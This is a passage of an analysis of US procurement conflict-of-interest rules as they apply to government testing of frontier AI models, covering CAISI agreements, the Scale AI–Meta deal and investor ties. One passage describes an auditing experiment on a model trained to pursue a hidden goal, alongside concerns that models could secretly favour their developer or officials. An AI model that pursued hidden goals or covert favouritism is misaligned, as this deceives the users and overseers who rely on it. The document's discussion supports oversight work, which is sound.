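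One method is to repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose Lab A runs 100 tasks and gives up too early on ten that its model could complete. If officials picked 20 tasks at random and retested them thoroughly, they would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If they found one, they could retest more tasks. Lab A would also have a reason to try harder if it knew officials would retest some tasks but not which ones.

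The calculation assumes that officials can draw out the model's abilities as well as Lab A's best testers can. If they cannot, their results will match Lab A's low scores and give false reassurance. An agency that lacks this skill would also struggle to satisfy the proposal's test for acceptable risk through oversight. It would have to reduce the risk to a minimal level by other means or ask for a waiver.

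The most convincing assessment of Lab A's own model would probably come from an independent tester that consults Lab A briefly, with officials repeating the tests.

### The case for flexibility when experts are scarce

A strict approach to conflicts of interest could give the agency worse information. For example, if a model had ten dangerous abilities, Lab A's testers might find eight but report only six, while an independent company with little experience might find three. The agency would learn more from Lab A despite its bias. Officials who knew about the conflict could also treat a reassuring report with suspicion.

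PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, welcomed the proposal's flexibility for foreign aid contracts. It expected the State Department to have less expertise in writing them, so the department might depend more on advice from companies that wanted the work. PubKGroup also thought the line between helping to design a contract and competing for it would need close management.

The argument for flexibility is strongest when the agency needs knowledge that only a lab has and can check what the lab tells it. It is weaker when the agency wants the lab's judgment, because officials would not know if Lab A found eight abilities and reported only six. The two it left out might be the most dangerous, since disclosing those would hurt sales most.

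### How exceptions could become routine

If every capable tester has ties to a lab, an official can truthfully write in each waiver that no company without a conflict can do the work. The ban on class waivers would require a separate decision for each contract, but officials could reuse the same explanation. Even if each decision is reasonable, the agency could end up waiving the rule for all its important tests.

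Easy exceptions also reduce the pressure to create an alternative. An agency that can hire Lab A this year has less reason to pay for training independent testers, so it will probably face the same shortage next year. The Air Force created the Aerospace Corporation only after Congress objected to its arrangement with TRW.

The proposal would put the explanations in contract files but would not require agencies to publish them or report how often they made exceptions, so outsiders might not notice the pattern. Acceptance of risk could be even less visible than waivers, since it might never reach a senior official.

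It would be better to treat scarcity as a temporary reason for an exception. An agency could limit each exception to one contract, publish the number it grants, and require a plan for finding or training an independent tester before the next one. This would cost money, and an urgent test might still justify hiring a conflicted expert. But if an agency grants the same exception for several years without taking any of these steps, it would be hard to justify the exception by scarcity.

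### How a waiver can end a protest

In Nortel, GAO noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows waivers but said nobody had requested or approved one. A valid waiver might have removed the ground on which the protest succeeded.

If Tester C protested that Lab A could not test its own model impartially, the agency could ask the head of the contracting activity to waive the conflict rules. If that official approved a written request describing the conflict and found that applying the rules would not be in the government's interest, C could no longer win simply by proving the conflict, because the official would have lawfully waived the rules C relied on. The conflict claim in the Goldbelt Nighthawk protest failed because of a waiver.

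C could still challenge the waiver itself, for example by arguing that the wrong official had signed it, or that the request mentioned Lab A's own model but not its interest in its rivals' results. C could also pursue unrelated complaints, such as a mistake in comparing prices. If the waiver survived, Lab A's test would be no more objective than before.

Section 9.503 does not specify when an agency must issue a waiver. The proposal would require one before the award if the officer could not accept a risk of impaired objectivity. It would also require a fuller explanation, giving a protester more to examine. But a carefully written waiver would probably be as hard to overturn as one under the current rule.

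### From the 2011 proposal to the 2022 deadline

The government had tried to rewrite these rules before. In 2010 the Defense Department left most of its ambitious proposal to a team working on rules for all agencies. The three agencies published that team's proposal on 26 April 2011. They withdrew it on 19 March 2021 because so much time had passed and circumstances might have changed.

Congress restarted the work with the 2022 Act. The agencies published the new proposal about seven months after the Act's June 2024 deadline, and the comment period ended on 17 March 2025. The regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the case that September.

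The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, under way by then, could have implemented the 2022 Act, but it left out the proposal. In *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, Bradley told Commerce Department buying offices that the interim text of Part 3 "does not implement" the proposal and that "subsequent policy" would address it. Confusingly, the memorandum also lists the 2022 Act among the laws retained in Part 9. The overhauled Part 9 keeps subpart 9.5 and its waiver section where they were.

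The formal proposals of June 2026 did not fill the gap, because they cover Part 3 but not Part 9. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes them as the first four of twelve. The CGP's *Friday Flash 06 26 2026* (2026) lists the Part 3 proposal as FAR Case 2026-007, separate from the unfinished conflict rule.

The overhaul moves many examples and optional practices into guidance outside the regulation, which could also affect what a final rule contains. Congress required definitions, examples and standard terms on organizational conflicts, so the council cannot simply drop those. The Act does not list acceptance of risk among its requirements, so a later version of the rule could change or omit it.

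In a July 2026 letter, Peters and colleagues asked for a timetable and asked which reviews remained. The council does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

### What an officer can use in December 2026

Subpart 9.5 still applies, in its original wording or the overhaul's lightly edited version, but a contracting officer hiring a model tester can already adopt much of the 2025 proposal. The current rules require the solicitation to include a notice about any significant potential conflict but provide no standard wording, so the officer could ask bidders to name their AI clients and report new ones within five days. The officer could also require a mitigation plan, make it part of the contract and reserve the right to repeat the tests.

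The officer cannot yet use the proposed power to accept a risk, so if these measures do not adequately reduce a significant conflict, the officer must still either refuse the award or seek a waiver.

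## 2024 to 2026: the same AI firms build, supply, help test and advise

A contracting officer has to refuse an award or seek a waiver only if the conflict rules apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all build frontier models, sell AI to the government and let officials test their models, and people from all five have advised the government. But the conflict rules in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation cover only contracts as the regulation defines them, and the companies do much of this under other kinds of agreements.

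### What the five companies sell and whom they advise

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI for national security work. Each was worth up to $200 million, though OpenAI's started with about $2 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, signed deals for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for the first year, so they presumably cared more about later sales than about revenue from these deals.

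The companies' advisory roles have changed with the administration. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company on an AI safety board. It ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, advised President Trump in the first months of 2025. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, joined the president's council of science advisers in 2026. The White House told AP that Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks.

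Companies can also influence the government through standards. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute launched a consortium to help it write guidance on testing AI, with more than 200 members including universities, unions and non-profits, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also members.

| Company | Sales to government | Testing agreement with CAISI | Advisory and standards work |
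|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement; ChatGPT through GSA | 2024, later renegotiated | Homeland security board; consortium |
| Anthropic | Pentagon agreement; Claude through GSA | 2024, later renegotiated | Homeland security board; consortium |
| Google | Pentagon agreement; Gemini through GSA | May 2026 | Homeland security board; consortium; a co-founder on the president's science council |
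| Microsoft | Copilot, and OpenAI's models hosted on its computers | May 2026 | Homeland security board; consortium |
| xAI | Pentagon agreement; Grok through GSA | May 2026 | Its founder advised the president in 2025 |

Anthropic's sales to the government are in doubt. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration planned to stop using its tools within six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but CIO Dive reports that federal judges backed it in April. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic had two lawsuits pending. CAISI kept its testing agreement with the company throughout.

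### How CAISI's testing agreements work

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, describes what the companies agreed to.

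A lab gives CAISI a model before its public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do, not just how reliably it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI can share information with the lab, which may then voluntarily improve the model. CAISI can also test the model again after release.

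By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total shows that labs hand over models, but NIST does not break it down by company or report how often a lab changed anything as a result. Outsiders cannot easily work this out, because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments later that year.

This arrangement differs from the hypothetical contract in which Lab A tests its own model, because here officials run the tests and judge the results. A lab can still affect the outcome through what it provides. If Lab A hands over its model only one week before release, officials may miss abilities that they would have found in a month, which would make the model look safer.

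Conflict rules for contractors would be a poor remedy for this. They work mainly by keeping a company away from work it might bias, and nobody can test Lab A's unreleased model without Lab A's involvement. A minimum testing period would help more, but CAISI would need the labs to agree to it.

### When the conflict rules apply

If two companies give an agency the same advice about the same model but only one has a contract, the agency might have to check only that one for conflicts of interest.

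| Legal form | AI example | Does subpart 9.5 apply? | Would the 2025 proposal apply? | Other conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service contract | The Defense Department's 2022 umbrella agreements for AI testing services | Yes | Yes, above $350,000 | Contract terms; rules on personal conflicts if the work supports purchasing |
| Purchase of a commercial product or service | GSA's deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Yes | Not to products; to services above $350,000 | Limits that the company accepted in earlier contracts |
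| Other transaction agreement | The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | No | No | Whatever terms the agency negotiates |
| Cooperative research agreement | CAISI's agreement with OpenMined | No | No | Ethics rules for the agency's own staff |
| No-cost agreement | The 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | No | No | Ethics rules for the agency's own staff |
| Grant | National Science Foundation grants for research on safe AI | No | No | The recipient must disclose conflicts under the agency's policy |
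| Advisory committee | The president's council of science advisers | No | No | Balanced membership; criminal conflict law for some members |

Agencies cannot choose freely from this list. Federal law generally requires a procurement contract when an agency's main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own use, so CAISI could not buy a safety test with a grant. It also could not pay for one through a cooperative research agreement, because federal money may not go to the outside partner under such an agreement. CAISI would therefore normally need a contract to pay Lab A to test models, and subpart 9.5 would apply.

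So the rules mostly don't cover unpaid help or prototypes. Leaving out unpaid help makes some sense in purchasing law, since the government is not relying on work it has paid for. But free advice can be as biased as paid advice, as McKinsey's memo to the incoming health secretary showed.

### Prototypes for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's agreements are the most valuable example of work that the conflict of interest rules don't cover. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic were prototype other transaction agreements, which are also hard for competitors to protest. The Pentagon can negotiate conflict terms for such an agreement, but subpart 9.5 does not require it to.

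If the Pentagon chose a company competitively to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order full production from that company without another competition. Suppose Lab A builds a prototype planning tool and also proposes the measures the Pentagon will use to judge it. If the tool passes, Lab A gets a much larger production deal by meeting measures it helped write.

The Pentagon could make the production deal as an ordinary contract. Subpart 9.5 would then apply, and an officer would at least have to consider the conflict. The 2025 proposal might help that officer less than expected, because its definition of biased ground rules requires "a Government contract", and Lab A could argue that its prototype agreement was not one.

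A strict rule would have drawbacks here too. Agencies want the developer of a prototype to say what the technology can do, and subpart 9.5 makes an exception for development contractors. Having a different company set the measures of success would remove most of the problem without excluding Lab A from production.

### Research partners and the standards consortium

In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). NIST calls the arrangement a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and results, and the laboratory must protect the partner's trade secrets.

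The conflict-of-interest provisions in the statute on these agreements concern officials. For example, an agency must have standards for cases in which its current or former employees negotiate such an agreement with it. The statute does not require agencies to consider whether the partner sells products that the research might affect. This omission seems minor for OpenMined, which is not a frontier lab, but it would matter more if Lab A were the partner and the research produced a test for the kind of model Lab A makes.

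The labs in the 2024 consortium also joined through cooperative research agreements. Suppose the consortium discusses how to measure whether a model leaks private data, and Lab A's engineers argue for a method that happens to suit their model. The institute adopts the method, GSA later uses it to compare models for federal offices, and Lab A scores well and wins the sale. GSA's use of the method is plausible because GSA and CAISI agreed in March 2026 to work together on evaluation.

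If an agency had paid Lab A to write the method, the rule on specifications and work statements might have barred Lab A from that sale, but here the only contract is the sale itself. The 2025 proposal would not treat Lab A's influence as biased ground rules, and subpart 9.5 already exempts companies that act as industry representatives when they help write specifications.

However, Lab A would have to persuade a group that includes its rivals and many organizations with nothing to sell. Open discussion probably protects the government better than a confidential draft by one lab. That protection is weaker when only the labs understand the technical choice, or when all of them would benefit from the same weak test.

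### Lab executives on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs committees that advise the government. It requires a fair balance of viewpoints and safeguards against inappropriate influence by "any special interest", and most meetings must be open to the public. The Act does not apply when an official calls one executive for an opinion.

A member's duties depend on why the agency appointed them. Someone appointed to speak for an industry is a representative, and the criminal law on financial conflicts does not cover representatives. Someone appointed to give independent expert judgement is usually a special government employee, a temporary official whom the law does cover.

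Even then, ethics regulations allow an expert employed by Lab A to advise on a rule for all AI developers, provided that the rule would not affect Lab A differently from the others. This exception covers her salary but not her shares, so she would need a waiver if she owned a large stake in Lab A. The official who appointed her could grant one after deciding that the need for her services outweighed the conflict.

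These rules are better suited to broad policy than to test design. A recommendation that all models undergo a month of testing might affect every lab similarly, but one about which hacking tasks to include could favour one lab without the committee noticing.

### The exemption for commercial products

Subpart 9.5 applies to commercial purchases as well as custom work. The 2025 proposal would exempt contracts for commercial products and any contract worth $350,000 or less. It would still cover an agency's direct contracts for commercial services.

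The Federal Register notice gives several reasons for covering services. Conflicts often arise when the government buys services, and the 2022 Act specifically mentions consulting. Services also made up 61 percent of the larger contracts that agencies awarded through commercial procedures in fiscal 2023, so exempting them would have left out most of these contracts. For products, the notice refers only to their "nature" and to the protections in service contracts. The reasoning is presumably that a product such as a laptop does not exercise judgement on the government's behalf.

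It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as a product or a service. If Lab A licenses a copy that an agency installs on its own computers, the agency is fairly clearly buying a product. But most agencies pay for access to models that run on the supplier's computers. Federal purchasing data classifies this kind of hosted software as a service, which suggests that the proposal would cover it.

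Lab A could argue that its model is a product rather than a service. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines most commercial services by "specific tasks performed or specific outcomes to be achieved", which seems to describe consulting better than a chatbot subscription. It also treats things that companies license to the general public as products. An officer could defend either answer, so one agency might treat the same model as a product and another as a service. A final rule could settle this in one sentence.

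Whether AI models count as commercial products would not affect Lab A's position as a tester. Testing is a service, so the proposal would cover a large contract to evaluate models either way. The exemption for commercial products matters when an agency later buys a model. Suppose an agency pays Lab A $2 million to draft criteria for choosing a chatbot. That contract is for services, and the contracting officer should add a term barring Lab A from selling the agency the chatbot. If the officer forgets, and the agency classes the chatbot as a commercial product, the proposal would not require anyone to check for the conflict before Lab A won the sale.

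The $350,000 threshold could matter as much as the exemption. A $1 chatbot order falls far below it, but staff may come to depend on the chatbot, which can shape what the agency thinks it needs before it makes a much larger purchase. The proposal included a request for comments on whether to cover small contracts that lead to large ones. Covering them would be a sensible change for AI.

### GSA's contract clause on language models

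GSA has drafted a contract clause for AI, but it hardly deals with conflicts of interest. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers matters such as data ownership, security incidents and political neutrality. It does not require suppliers to report that they also help test models or advise the government on AI.

A few of its terms would help indirectly:

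- The government could run its own automated tests on a model at any time and keep the questions secret.
- On request, a supplier would have to provide existing documents about known biases in its system, including commercial ones.
- A supplier could not use government data to inform its business decisions.
- A contractor would have to disclose every AI system that it used to perform the contract.

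The last of these could reveal a conflict that an officer might otherwise miss. Testers often use one model to grade another's answers, so Tester C might use Lab A's model to grade answers from competitors' models. But C would have up to 30 days after the award to disclose this, unless the officer asked sooner, and the clause does not specify what the officer should do with the information.

The term on bias would cover a model that recommends its maker's other products, but not a lab that has an interest in how the government tests models.

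GSA published a revised draft in June 2026 and took comments until 3 August, according to the Federal Register's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft concerns protecting data in large language models. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains that the draft would apply to commercial products and services but not to a model built into a common product such as a word processor. It would also set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

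That division would make it easier to see which companies supply a system, and one of the requirements PubKGroup describes covers the risk of foreign control. A domestic lab's stake in testing is a different problem, and an officer worried about it would have to use subpart 9.5 or write a separate term.

### Do the labs' many roles bias the testing?

Defenders of the voluntary agreements can point out that the government needs the labs' help. Officials cannot remove the safeguards from a closed model they do not have, and the labs know most about how their own models behave. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said CAISI's scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. Microsoft benefits from the arrangement, but the point is reasonable.

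Evaluators need less cooperation from a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In 2026 CAISI evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The leading American labs generally keep the weights of their best models private.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded when they had the model's weights and training data, but a team that could only ask the model questions failed. The experiment involved one model with a planted goal, so it does not establish how well auditors would do in general, but it suggests that an independent tester without the labs' cooperation could miss something important.

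The foundation nevertheless worries about conflicts of interest, mainly in the executive branch. It is concerned that a model could secretly favour a particular person or institution. It argues that the executive branch has good reason to check whether a model favours its developer, but little reason to check whether it favours the executive branch. The executive branch also buys from the labs, grants export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. A lab that wants to keep its government business may guess what officials would like and adjust its model without being asked.

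Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is mixed evidence that labs give officials what they want. Anthropic refused to change its limits on weapons even though it risked losing a large agreement, but the Pentagon's response may have made other labs more careful. Officials have also pressed for changes in how models behave. GSA's first draft clause would have stopped models from refusing government requests because of the supplier's own policies.

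The foundation may be too confident that the executive branch will catch a model that favours its developer. If CAISI found a serious fault in a model used throughout several departments, those departments might have to replace it, and there are few alternatives. Officials who had promoted the model might prefer a reassuring report. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to evaluate American models for dangers, act as industry's main contact in government and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A harsh report on an American model could make it harder to oppose such regulation.

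The labs also have a commercial interest in the testing agreements. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements were a form of "political insurance" for companies choosing an AI supplier. If customers see it that way, an agreement with CAISI helps a lab sell models whatever the tests find. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may sincerely want better testing, but it would also benefit if the government tester it already has an agreement with were well respected.

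The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within GAO, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. This would remove the president's control over the results but would not by itself solve the shortage of experts. GAO would also have to keep the testing separate from its decisions on bid protests, since a losing bidder might protest a purchase that relied on GAO's own tests.

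Publishing more about the existing arrangements would be quicker. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the labs have promised or how much say the labs have over the tests.

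CAISI could also put conflict terms into its agreements without a change in the law. It could ask each lab to list its current government bids, name the employees who help design tests, and promise that its later bids will not use what those employees learn. A lab might object, and CAISI cannot force it to sign, but a lab willing to hand over an unreleased model without its safeguards has already agreed to something much harder than disclosure.

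## 2023 to 2026: when an investor, cloud provider or chip supplier shares the conflict

Even if every lab told CAISI about its own government bids, CAISI would not learn which other companies gain when a lab's models do well. Amazon and Google, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic and also rent it computing capacity. If an agency hired Amazon or Google to test models, the contracting officer would have to decide how far to treat Anthropic's interests as that company's own.

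### When two companies count as one

The main test is whether the two companies are affiliates, which depends on the power to control. A majority of the votes is clearly enough to give control. Below a majority, the officer has to look at the facts, and the definition does not specify which facts matter.

The overhaul text published by the Department of Energy (2026) refers to a separate, more helpful definition of affiliates for the debarment rules, which exclude untrustworthy companies from government work. The version in Casemine's *48 CFR 9.403* (2001) lists signs of control, including interlocking management or ownership, shared facilities and common use of employees. The list does not bind an officer assessing a conflict of interest, but the officer could reasonably use it.

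In the QualMed dispute, GAO treated two companies with the same parent as one. In the Turner dispute, it also considered a merger still under negotiation, but the courts rejected its reasoning. Contracting officers therefore have a fairly clear rule about subsidiaries but little guidance about large minority stakes.

The Federal Register proposal of January 2025 would help a little. If a company's advice to an agency leads to a ban on later work, and an affiliate asks the agency to waive the ban, the officer could consider the financial relationship between the two companies, the barriers to sharing information, any overlap in their work, existing controls and the corporate structure. These factors formally apply only to affiliates, but an officer could ask the same questions about any large investor.

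### An interest without control

A contractor can also have a conflict because of a company that it neither controls nor answers to. The current definition already mentions relationships, and under the proposed definition a conflict can result from "relationships with other entities or their affiliates". The officer asks whether the relationship gives the contractor its own reason to favour the other company, rather than treating the two as one.

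In one of the proposal's examples, a contractor that helps an agency evaluate technical proposals has a conflict if one of its clients is bidding, even without any ownership tie between them. A firm that earned money from OpenAI would therefore have a conflict in scoring OpenAI's bid. The proposal classes this as an unfair competitive advantage, so the officer could not simply accept the risk.

Control still matters for later contracts, because a limitation on future contracting covers only the contractor and its affiliates. An investor that owns part of the contractor but is not an affiliate could bid on a contract whose criteria the contractor wrote.

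### Scale AI before Meta's investment

Scale AI, which the AI Safety Institute chose as its first outside evaluator, shows why both tests matter. Its main business is labelling data that developers use to train models. Under its 2024 Defense Department contract, Scale was to work with military staff on a reserved set of questions and good answers, then score existing models against them, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024). The scores would help identify models ready for military use. Scale could therefore influence which models the department bought, even if it had no model to sell.

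Scale already had ties to the companies whose models it might score. DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia among Scale's partners. Fortune (2025) later reported that Scale claimed to serve "every leading large language model", including by refining training data and testing performance. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also invested in Scale's May 2024 funding round.

No lab seems to have controlled Scale at that point, so an officer would probably have found that it was not affiliated with any of them. But Scale would be judging its customers' models, some of which had been trained on its data, so a bad score could reflect poorly on its own work. Because it had a wide range of customers, it had little reason to favour one lab but some reason to score them all generously. An officer could reasonably have hired Scale after asking for a list of its clients and arranging for military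 staff to repeat some of the tests.

The same analysis applied when the AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI in February 2025. The tests would cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and the institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policy. Scale described an approach in which "independent entities conduct the technical testing". It called the arrangement a partnership and mentioned no payment from the institute, so subpart 9.5 may not have applied.

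### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale. It received a 49 percent non-voting stake, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. The deal also substantially expanded the two companies' commercial relationship, according to Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). CNBC reported that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025).

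Meta would not be an affiliate if an officer counted only its votes. It gained no additional board seat, and fewer than a dozen of Scale's 1,500 employees followed Wang, according to Tech Edition (2025). But the definition also covers indirect control. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reports, citing a person familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control. If that is right, Wang could control Scale while reporting to Meta's chief executive.

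Wang would then be Scale's affiliate, because the definition includes individuals. Meta would be an affiliate only if it could direct his votes. Meta could threaten his job, but he had a legal duty to Scale as a director. His cash and equity in the deal were also worth more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025), so the threat of losing his salary would have given Meta little influence over him. One unnamed source is weak evidence in any case. An officer could have settled the question by asking Scale for its shareholder agreements.

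The officer could find a conflict without settling that question. Scale's managers now had reason to please their largest shareholder, which was also a growing customer. OpenAI's finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale (Fortune, 2025), but within days OpenAI and Google were moving to phase out their work with it, according to *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025). Google had been Scale's largest customer. Losing these customers was probably making Scale more dependent on the lab that owned half of it.

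Scale disputed that its independence had changed. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information, and said that the company's safeguards included recusal for directors with conflicts. Scale's interim chief executive said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). These assurances matter to customers worried about confidentiality, but, like a firewall, they would not make Scale's scores impartial.

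After June 2025, an officer should have found a significant potential conflict in any job where Scale judged models from Meta or its competitors. Scale could have kept labelling data while someone else did the scoring. Meta published the weights of its Llama models at the time, so other testers could easily have obtained them.

### What the agencies did about Scale

CAISI does not appear to have announced whether it kept, changed or ended its agreement with Scale. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a five-year agreement with Scale worth up to $100 million, beginning with a $40.7 million project to provide data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In May 2026 it raised the ceiling to $500 million.

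Much of this work has little to do with judging models, but Scale's announcement of the increase, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), also lists a platform for testing and evaluating generative AI on classified networks. A military office could use it to compare Meta's models with those of Meta's rivals. Scale's influence would be limited if officials wrote the tests and scored the answers, but much greater if its own staff did.

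The agreement is a production other transaction agreement (Washington Technology, *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*, 2026), so subpart 9.5 does not apply. Military offices can also start new projects under it without another competition, which gives rivals one less chance to raise the conflict. The Pentagon may have negotiated conflict terms anyway, but Scale's announcement does not mention any.

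Scale AI (2025) announced that South Korea's AI Safety Institute had also signed a memorandum of understanding with the company in October 2025. Google and OpenAI had reacted much faster than either government, perhaps because they had a more immediate worry. Their training data could have been valuable to Meta, whereas a biased test would mostly harm whoever relied on the result.

### Who owns and supplies the leading labs

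Scale is a tester partly owned by a lab, whereas several large technology companies own part of a lab and might themselves help test models. The table lists the main deals that the companies announced or the press reported. Several of the sums are maximums that depend on later events.

| Companies | Ownership | Cloud or chip deal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27 percent in October 2025, then worth about $135 billion | OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services; it also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue |
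| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested by late 2024; $5 billion more in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow | Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google and Anthropic | About 14 percent in early 2025; $10 billion more in April 2026, with up to $30 billion to follow | Anthropic gained access to up to one million Google chips in October 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services |
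| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Anthropic planned to use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems at first |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | A September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion; a $30 billion investment in February 2026 | OpenAI planned to install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| SpaceX and xAI | SpaceX bought all of xAI in February 2026 | None needed, since they are one group |

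SpaceX and xAI are affiliates under any reading of the term, so if the Pentagon paid SpaceX to evaluate AI models for a satellite network, xAI's Grok would count as SpaceX's own product.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft is an affiliate of OpenAI. Microsoft's 27 percent stake could be enough to control a company whose other shareholders were small and scattered, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board. Microsoft is therefore probably not an affiliate, though its contracts with OpenAI might give it more influence than its shares do.

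Some of these companies have invested in competing labs. Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. An investor in two rivals has less reason to help one at the other's expense, but more reason to want lenient tests for both.

The same investors work closely with the government. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed deals with Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business to expand the use of AI on classified networks (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*). Microsoft's testing agreement with CAISI includes joint work on the science of evaluation (Microsoft, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*). Officials could later use methods from that work to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

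### What each kind of tie rewards

Shares create the broadest incentive, because their value depends on everything that might affect the lab's future. An investor with a $100 billion stake gains $1 billion if the share price rises by 1 percent, far more than almost any testing contract would pay. The investor would also gain if a harsh report on a rival sent customers to the lab it has invested in.

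A revenue share depends only on sales. Suppose a test leads a lab to spend $500 million on better safeguards without losing any customers. Shareholders bear that cost, but a partner that receives a percentage of revenue loses nothing. The partner would care much more about a report that delayed the lab's next model.

A cloud commitment gives the provider an interest more like a lender's. If a lab has promised to buy $100 billion of computing over ten years, the provider wants the lab to remain able to pay. A mildly critical test report may not matter to the provider, but one that threatened the lab's survival would. Providers also earn money by hosting models for other customers. A provider that hosts several labs' models loses less from a bad report on one of them, because customers can switch models without switching providers.

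A chip supplier that sells to every lab has little reason to care which one does best. It benefits mainly from the industry's growth, so it might resist a finding that labs should train large models more slowly. Nvidia also has an interest in which labs do best, because it owns shares in some of its customers and competes with Google's chips.

A company can have more than one of these incentives. An officer who asks only about shares might miss a hosting contract worth more to the company than its stake.

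### Cloud Firm B's share in Lab A

In the hypothetical case, Cloud Firm B owns 15 percent of Lab A and hosts the lab's model. The proposal's factors help show how B's position differs from Scale's.

| Factor | Scale AI and Meta after June 2025 | Cloud Firm B and Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | The lab owns 49 percent of the tester and is its customer | The tester owns 15 percent of the lab and earns hosting fees |
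| Information barriers | Scale promised to keep customers' data from Meta | B may see technical details as the host, so the officer should ask who has access |
| Overlapping work | Both worked on data for training AI models | Both sell access to Lab A's model |
| Corporate control | Non-voting shares, but one report gave Wang the votes | Depends on board seats, vetoes and the hosting agreement |
| Existing controls | Recusal for directors with conflicts | Unknown until B submits a plan |

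If B has no board seat or veto, a 15 percent stake is probably too small to make Lab A its affiliate. B still has a more direct conflict than Scale's, because a good report would raise the value of its stake. The officer should therefore keep B from assessing Lab A's model, and probably the models of Lab A's rivals too.

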